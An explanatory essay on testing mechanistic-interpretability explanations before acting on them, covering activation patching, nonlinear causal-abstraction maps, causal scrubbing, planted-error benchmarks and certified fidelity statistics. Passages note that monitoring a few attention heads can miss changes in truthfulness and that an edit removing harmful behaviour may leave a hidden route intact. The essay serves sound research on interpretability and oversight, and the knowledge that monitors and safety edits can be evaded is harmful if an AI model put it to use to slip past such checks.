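But a direction's having a larger effect than the whole state doesn't prove that it is wrong. The residual-stream direction that passed Makelov's checks also had a larger effect, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. A direction can also be wrong without exceeding the whole state, as in the three-unit network, where the mixed direction has exactly the same effect as copying all three units.

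Tanyel and Ayvaz caution that their figures apply only to patching, not to steering, ablation or weight edits. They tested only models without instruction tuning. Their theory implies that patching along a simple difference between averages, which is what many steering vectors are, should often produce no excess, because that direction was not optimized for a larger effect.

### States that no input produces

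After the patch in the three-unit network, the hidden units have the values 3, 2 and 1. No input could produce these values, because on every input h₂ is 0 and h₁ equals h₃. The network's behaviour on ordinary inputs doesn't show what it will do in such a state.

An intervention can push a model's internal states away from those it normally produces. Grant and colleagues (2026), whose work Tanyel and Ayvaz describe, distinguish harmless changes of this kind, which don't affect behaviour, from ones they call pernicious, which activate hidden pathways and can change previously dormant behaviour. A researcher who sees the output change as expected can't tell from this alone whether the intervention used the normal mechanism or a hidden one.

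Checking the size of the change is not enough either. In the two-number example, the patch along (2, 1) moves the state by 0.89, less than the distance of 1 between the two natural states. The patch is abnormal only because it changes the second number, which stays the same in ordinary operation. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that patching along a direction never moves a state further than copying the whole state would, but can still activate a hidden pathway.

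### Matching any algorithm to any network

All the directions so far are linear, meaning straight lines through the space of activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) ask what happens without this restriction on the map that connects a network to a simple algorithm. The map converts a layer's activations into new values, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The researcher swaps those values between two runs and converts the result back into activations. DAS uses a rotation as the map, while Sutter's group allowed any reversible map.

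They proved that any algorithm can then be a perfect causal abstraction of any network, at least for swaps between values from real inputs, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input, so no two inputs lead to the same activations.
- Every possible output can result from some activations at each layer.
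- The order of the algorithm's steps can fit into the order of the network's layers.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

These assumptions are not very restrictive. Sutter and colleagues show that, if rounding is ignored, transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

A flexible enough map can produce this result by implementing the algorithm itself, even if the network doesn't. Every input produces distinct activations, so the map can identify the input and work out whatever value the algorithm would compute from it. After a swap, it can convert the new values into activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. For the network that adds three numbers, one map could support the hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers first, and another that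 it adds the last two first. Both would have an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can find such a map from limited data, so the researchers tried to train some. One experiment used a small network trained on a version of the earlier matching task with two pairs of items. For the two algorithms that compare the pairs, linear maps gave much lower accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones. Nonlinear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. An engineer choosing a layer would therefore have a clear reason to prefer the earlier ones if she used the linear results, but almost no basis for choosing if she used the nonlinear results.

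Accuracy for a third algorithm, which copies the first item, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that even their nonlinear maps were not powerful enough. But the most complex maps reached over 80% for one of the other algorithms, even in a network that had random weights and had learned nothing about the task.

The results on name completion were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters against an algorithm that tracks the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy in untrained models of every size. In the largest model, a complex enough map was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

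This is a good reason to restrict the maps. Linear maps at least improved as the model learned the task, whereas the most complex ones scored almost the same before and after it learned. Nonlinear maps also did badly when test sentences used names absent from training, so some of their success probably came from memorising names.

It is hard to decide how strict to be. Some networks seem to represent some concepts nonlinearly, and linear maps would miss those concepts. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise, they know of no principled way to trade off a map's accuracy against its complexity. They lean towards the linear results on name completion but admit they cannot formally justify this. Linearity is not a complete safeguard either, because the mixed direction in the three-unit network is linear.

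### When a working edit is enough

For someone who only wants to control a model, a wrong explanation may do no harm. Suppose an engineer edits one of the five heads that worked in the truthfulness experiment because she believes the model stores truthfulness there. Her belief is unjustified, but the edit works as well as any the researchers found. Makelov and colleagues similarly don't count the use of a dormant pathway against fact editing, because its purpose is to change the model. If the engineer has measured the edit's effect and side effects on prompts like those she cares about, she can rely on these measurements without knowing the mechanism.

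She can't use the same success to justify monitoring the model. Wang and Veitch note that if changes at many unrelated places can alter truthfulness, monitoring a few heads will not reliably detect a change in it. A successful edit also doesn't show where it will stop working. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest that an edit trained to remove harmful behaviour might suppress it through a route the network doesn't normally use, leaving the original route in place. They did not test this, but it can happen in the three-unit network.

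Suppose the output is harmful and an engineer wants it to be 0. She can remove the mixed direction by setting the activation's component along it to zero. For an input of 1, the hidden units change from 1, 0 and 1 to 0.5, −0.5 and 1, and the output is −1 + 1, or 0. The output is also 0 for every other ordinary input. But h₃ still carries the number, and the edit only cancels its effect by adding an equal and opposite amount through h₂. Now suppose that h₁ stays at 0 on a few unusual inputs. This doesn't affect the original network's output, which doesn't depend on h₁, but it leaves the edit with nothing to remove, so the harmful output remains.

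| Edit | Output for an ordinary input of 1 | Output for an unusual input of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the mixed direction | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off h₃ | 0 | 0 |

If switching off h₃ even slightly worsens performance, removing the mixed direction will score better in tests on ordinary inputs. But with that intervention, the harmful output will return at full strength on the unusual inputs. Further training could cause the same failure on ordinary inputs, because it could change h₁ without worsening the network's own answers.

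## How can an explanation be tested before anyone acts on it?

An engineer can test an explanation by using it to predict the effects of several interventions, then measuring those effects in the full model. Some of the interventions should change parts that the explanation leaves out, because those parts caused many of the selection errors described so far. Several existing tests do some of this, but each detects only some omissions.

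### Rival explanations of the same network

In statistics, a quantity is *identifiable* if enough data would narrow it down to a single value. Explanations of neural networks are often not identifiable, even for tiny networks. A researcher who looks for a circuit and then interprets it may find several circuits that fit equally well, and a researcher who starts with an algorithm may find it in several places in the network. These rival explanations can point to different components, so an explanation that fits well may still lead an engineer to the wrong intervention.

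In a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, an author writing as unruly abstractions studied a network small enough to check completely. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, and it computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. The author listed every possible subcircuit, meaning every choice of neurons and connections to keep. Several gave the right answer for all four combinations of inputs, but they didn't all keep the same neurons.

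Comparing outputs on more inputs did not settle which subcircuit was right. The two best candidates, numbers 34 and 44, remained about equally good when the author added noise to the inputs or used much larger ones, such as 0 and 10 instead of 0 and 1. Changing the values of neurons that each subcircuit shared with the full network helped only a little. Number 34 predicted the results slightly better when the new values were in the normal range. At extreme values, most subcircuits passed, probably because these neurons level off at large inputs, so every subcircuit ends up in the same flat region.

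The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, separated the candidates by patching. Several subcircuits got perfect scores when the author patched their own neurons. When the author patched the rest of the network instead, number 34 scored highest on both tests, one in each direction. Putting a clean subcircuit into a corrupted run can give different results from putting the corrupted remainder into a clean run, because each patch fixes only the neurons it replaces and the other neurons react.

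Even then, versions of number 34 that kept the same neurons but used different connections all scored the same. An engineer would have some reason to prefer one set of neurons but no basis for deciding which connection to cut. This is only one toy network, but if matching outputs cannot identify the right explanation with four hidden neurons, it is unlikely to do so in a language model.

### Causal scrubbing

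*Causal Scrubbing*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a way to test all of an explanation's claims about what is irrelevant at the same time. In one example, a network receives three numbers and reports whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. According to the explanation, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the results, while the third number and component C are irrelevant.

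If this explanation is right, many activations are interchangeable. On the input (5, 6, 7), a researcher can replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, and C's activation with one from any input. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows, choosing the other inputs at random. If the model then performs worse on average, its performance depends on something that should be irrelevant under the explanation.

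Scrubbing can reveal a missing part of an OR gate. Suppose both heads in the gate are on for some inputs and off for others, and the explanation includes only the first head. Scrubbing gives the second head an activation from a random input. Sometimes the second head will then be on when the first is off, and the output will be wrong. But this works only if the dataset contains both kinds of input. If every input turns both heads on, the replacement activation is on too, and the output doesn't change.

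Scrubbing cannot find a backup that stays off in every ordinary run. In the earlier circuit where U drives A, component B turns on only if someone switches off A. B is off on every input the researcher can sample from, so replacing its activation on one input with its activation on another has no effect. The explanation that omits B therefore gets a perfect score, but an engineer who relies on it will still make the wrong choice.

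Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot rule out every wrong explanation, because it checks only whether the explanation groups inputs correctly. For example, it cannot distinguish a component that holds a number from one that holds twice that number, since both group inputs the same way. The difference matters to an engineer who plans to set the component to a particular value.

### Changing the omitted parts

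A more direct test is to leave the circuit alone and change the parts outside it. If those parts are irrelevant, the output should stay the same. In the circuit with the backup, forcing B on while U is off raises the output from 0 to 3, so B can produce the behaviour.

The result depends on the values the researcher tries. B is never on in an ordinary run, so values taken from other inputs would not reveal its effect. In the XOR network, normal values in the excluded neurons had little effect, but extreme values made even the best subcircuits fail. Extreme values can also cause false alarms, because the network may never produce them, even after the engineer's planned intervention. The test also shows only that B can affect the output, not when B comes on.

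Ablating groups of components can answer that question. Switching off A alone leaves the output unchanged, but switching off B as well brings it to 0. To avoid testing every group, a researcher can switch off A, see which omitted components become more active, and then switch those off too. This would quickly find B, but not the second head in an OR gate, because that head is already on and its activation doesn't change when the first is switched off. In such cases, the researcher has to guess which components might do the same job and ablate them together.

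Tests that reward small circuits can mislead someone who wants to switch a behaviour off. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, develops statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localized there, and whether the circuit is minimal. It applies these tests to six published circuits. Minimality is a reasonable aim for a short description, but it favours a circuit with one head of an OR gate over a circuit with both. The one-head circuit is the worse guide to switching the behaviour off, because either head can produce the behaviour and both must be disabled.

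### Changing the inputs and the method of ablation

Researchers can also search for inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagree. This can reveal a condition that the explanation omits. For example, the circuit might match the model on English prompts but not on Italian ones. Searching over inputs alone cannot reveal errors that appear only after an intervention, so to find those, researchers have to search over pairs of an input and a change to the network.

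Ablating components in more than one way tests whether their ranking depends on what replaces their output. Suppose head X adds 5 to a score on every prompt, while head Y adds 2 on the relevant half of the prompts and nothing on the rest. On a relevant prompt, setting X's output to zero lowers the score by 5, and setting Y's to zero lowers it by 2. Replacing each head's output with its average across all prompts lowers the score by 0 for X and by 1 for Y, so the ranking reverses even though both measurements are correct.

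Redwood Research prefers replacing an activation with one from another input, because this removes the information in a component while keeping its usual range of values. Replacing it with zero or an average can put the model into states it doesn't normally reach. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose using the constant that least harms the model's performance, and report advantages over other methods for measuring a component's importance. These are good arguments about how to measure the information a component carries, but an engineer who plans to set a head to zero in a deployed model still needs to know what effect that change will have.

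If a ranking is the same under every method, it is less likely to be an artefact of one of them, but the methods can all fail in the same way. For example, if the researcher ablates only one head of an OR gate, the output may barely change whichever replacement she uses.

### Six planted errors

To compare ways of scoring explanations, researchers need systems whose correct explanation they already know. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of ten such systems. The ten include a gas of simulated molecules, populations of predators and prey, a network of genes, logic circuits, an early microprocessor and a small compiled transformer. Each system comes with an accepted simpler explanation, such as the ideal gas law for the molecules, and with versions in which the researchers deliberately broke the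 match between system and explanation.

They tried more than thirty scores. Some compare outputs, some compare how outputs respond to inputs, some measure the information in internal states, and some compare the results of interventions. Only scores of the last kind reliably separated good explanations from broken ones. The researchers also introduced their own, the *causal abstraction error* (CAE):

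CAE = average distance between the predicted result of an intervention and the actual result

An explanation can be tested by predicting the results of a random sample of interventions, translating the actual results into the explanation's terms, and averaging the error between the two. Some of the interventions also change variables that the explanation omits. The explanation predicts that these changes have no effect, so any effect adds to the error.

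Méloux and colleagues then planted six errors that are hard or impossible to detect from ordinary outputs. The table shows which errors each of three scores detected: interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), CAE without any changes to omitted variables, and the full CAE.

| Actual system | Explanation | IIA | CAE, omitted variables untouched | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A hidden resource affects the number of prey | Leaves out the resource | No | No | Yes |
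| 2. y is on if m is on, or if exactly one of a and b is on | y is on if m is on | No | No | Yes |
| 3. m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Output is on if M is at least 2, and M is always 0 or 2 | Output is on if M is at least 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | No | Yes | Yes |

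Several of these errors would mislead someone choosing an intervention. In error 4, an engineer who wants to change y would change m, which has no effect on y. In error 6, she would ignore m even though changing it works. Error 3 is harmless if she copies m from another run, because the two mistakes in the explanation cancel out. But if she wants z to be 9 and sets m directly, then based on the explanation she would set m to 9, and z would become 12.

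Two of the results for IIA are hard to reconcile with its usual definition. Swaps between real inputs never make M equal to 1, so IIA should miss error 5. In error 6, swapping m changes the actual output but not the predicted one, so IIA should catch it, just as it catches error 4. The benchmark's version of IIA probably differs from the one researchers apply to neural networks, so these two results are weak evidence of how IIA performs on neural networks. Its failure on the first three errors is expected under the usual definition.

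The evidence for changing omitted variables is also limited, because only two of the benchmark's ten systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, have omitted variables that the test could change. The main support therefore comes from errors 1 and 2, which the researchers designed to require this test. On error 5, the test made the broken explanation harder to distinguish from the correct one, because random changes to omitted variables raised the correct explanation's score too.

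For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation, but detecting rare errors takes many more. Méloux and colleagues tested an explanation of transformers that rank the items in a list. The explanation is wrong only when the first item is the smallest, which happens in one in ten random lists of ten items. A researcher would need 29 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing this error at least once (the paper's approximation gives 25), and about 3,000 if the error occurred once in 1,000 cases. The number of tests depends on how rare the error is, not on the size of the network, although each test takes more computation in a larger network.

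CAE is an average, so it can be low even when the error is large for the intervention an engineer is about to choose. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that CAE doesn't rule out the overly flexible maps that Sutter's group studied.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Any score from a sample may differ from the true value by chance. Asiaee proposes a way to state how large this difference could be. The researcher first chooses a distribution D of inputs and a distribution Π of interventions. She also chooses a score Y between 0 and 1, which might be 1 when the explanation correctly predicts the model's output after an intervention and 0 when it doesn't. The quantity she certifies is:

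θ = average of Y over inputs from D and interventions from Π

If she decides in advance to run *n* tests, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality puts the sample average within this distance of θ, except with probability δ:

√(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*)

For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the distance is 0.043. If the explanation was right in 97% of the tests, she could certify a fidelity of at least 92.7%.

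This guarantee fails if she checks the results every 100 tests and stops when they look good, because every check is another chance to be misled. Asiaee instead uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with 95% probability. The simplest version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible sample sizes. This makes the intervals wider, so after 1,000 tests the distance is 0.095 instead of 0.043. A more complicated version, based on a betting strategy, gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little.

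A researcher may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose a failure. Suppose an explanation fails on one type of intervention, which makes up 10% of Π, and works on all the others. Its true failure rate is 10%. After noticing the problem, she draws 70% of her tests from Π as before and devotes the other 30% entirely to the suspicious type. That type now makes up 37% of the tests, so the plain average would give a failure rate of 37%. To correct for this, she multiplies each score by a weight:

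weight = probability under Π / probability under the new sampling rule

The suspicious type gets a weight of 0.10/0.37, or about 0.27, and the average returns to 10%. Because 70% of the tests come from Π, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so no single test can dominate the result.

Asiaee tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, comparing several ways of reducing a layer of 512 units. The interventions swapped units between two images, each with a fixed probability. When that probability was 10%, keeping the 256 units with the most variable activations gave a fidelity of 99.0%. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify a fidelity of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141. When the probability was 50%, the fidelity of the same reduced network fell to 68.9%, and none of the reduced networks reached 90%.

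The choice of interventions also affected which method looked best. With 128 units, merging units gave a fidelity of 95.6% under the milder swaps, while keeping the most variable units gave 91.7%. Under the more severe swaps, the figures were 48.3% and 49.3%, a difference well within the uncertainty. Results from the milder swaps alone therefore don't show that merging is better under the more severe ones.

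Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on corrupted inputs, restored the clean values of the heads in a name-completion circuit (denoising), and measured how much of the right behaviour came back. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads all recovered 96% to 97%, and the betting method certified at least 90% for each after 102 to 118 tests. These estimates are precise, but they come only from denoising, so an engineer can't conclude that switching off the three heads in the smallest circuit would stop the behaviour. The score also counts anything below 0 as 0, so a patch that makes the output much worse gets the same score as one that does nothing.

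Adaptive sampling, which learns from earlier failures, performed about as well as ordinary random sampling at showing that a poor explanation had a fidelity below 70%. It took a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for random sampling, but was faster in three of five matched runs. It was slower at certifying a good explanation, taking 3,800 tests compared with 1,217 for random sampling.

A certificate covers only the average over the distribution of interventions that the researcher chose, so the explanation may still be wrong about the particular intervention it recommends. Asiaee also notes that the method estimates a score reliably but doesn't establish that the score measures the right thing.

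### A test of the choice itself

None of these tests asks directly whether the explanation leads to the best intervention. An engineer can test this in five steps.

1. Fix the goal, the prompts that matter, and the candidate interventions, including how large each change is. Decide how much side effects and effort count against a candidate.
2. Add candidates that the explanation would not suggest. These should include components it omits, a few groups of components, and random locations with edits trained as carefully as the others.
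3. Use the explanation to predict the value of every candidate, and write the predictions down before measuring anything.
4. Make each change in the full model and measure the result on inputs that played no part in finding the explanation or designing the edits. Let attention and everything else in the model react as it would in use.
5. Compare the predicted and measured rankings. Report the explanation's margin and the regret from following it, with confidence intervals.

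Suppose the explanation favours head A and predicts that it will beat head B, which lies outside the circuit, by 0.5. The engineer tests both changes on the same 100 prompts. On average, B does better by 0.4, and the differences on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, or 0.1, and the 95% confidence interval is:

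0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.1, or about 0.2 to 0.6

The interval excludes zero, so this is good evidence of a selection error. The regret from choosing A is probably at least 0.2, and it could be more than 0.6 if some third candidate is better than both. If the engineer considers any difference below 0.1 unimportant, she can stop testing and choose B over A. If her threshold is 0.3, she needs more prompts. Using 400 instead of 100 would halve the width of the interval.

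Testing both heads on the same prompts makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the effect of each change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3, mainly because some prompts are harder than others. If she tested A on one set of 100 prompts and B on another, the standard error of the difference would be 0.42, and the interval would run from about −0.4 to 1.2, so she could not tell which head was better. Asiaee recommends paired comparisons for the same reason. In the experiment on handwritten digits, a paired comparison found a difference of 0.033 between two methods. The betting method's margin of error was 0.016, small enough to show that the difference was real, while the simpler method's was 0.067.

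If the engineer compares A with 19 alternatives and reports whichever does best, that one may have beaten A by luck. A simple correction is to divide the 5% chance of error among the 19 comparisons, which widens the interval for B to about 0.1 to 0.7. With 1,000 alternatives, the corrected interval would just include zero, and she would need more data.

The candidate with the best measured result will also tend to look better than it is. If 20 candidates are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.1, the top scorer will look about 0.19 better than its true value on average. She should therefore measure the leading candidates again on new prompts before estimating how much she would gain by switching. Otherwise she would tend to overestimate the explanation's regret, because she would be comparing its choice with an alternative that came out on top partly by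 luck.

In the last step, the engineer reports regret as well as comparing the rankings, because a wrong ranking doesn't always matter. For example, if the explanation ranks the second-best candidate first and the interval for the difference runs from 0 to 0.05, the mistake may be too small to matter. The engineer should also report results by type of prompt when some failures would be much worse than others.

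### Why not test every candidate?

An engineer who can carry out this procedure for every candidate doesn't need an explanation to choose one, because she can pick the candidate with the best measured result. This is feasible for single heads in GPT-2 small, but testing every pair of heads on 100 prompts would take about a million runs. A larger model has far more heads, and each run takes more compute. Testing every steering vector is impossible because a vector can point in infinitely many directions.

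In these cases, an explanation is useful for making a shortlist. If it narrows the pairs of heads to 20, the engineer needs only 2,000 runs. The shortlist just needs to include the best pair, or one nearly as good, because the measurements will rank the 20.

The shortlist can fail at this too, and adding random pairs helps only if better options are common. Suppose the shortlist omits 50 pairs that are all better than anything on it. A random sample of 20 pairs would have about a 9% chance of including one of them, and she would need to sample more than 600 for a 95% chance. It is usually better to use the same runs to test candidates from a method with different weaknesses. If the explanation came from noising, she could add the components that rank highest under denoising.

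She can also check how often the shortlist includes the best option on problems small enough to test completely, such as choosing a single head for each of a range of tasks. If she tried 30 such problems and the shortlist included the best head every time, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. That figure would apply to pairs of heads only if the method shortlists pairs as well as it does single heads, which is doubtful when the heads interact.
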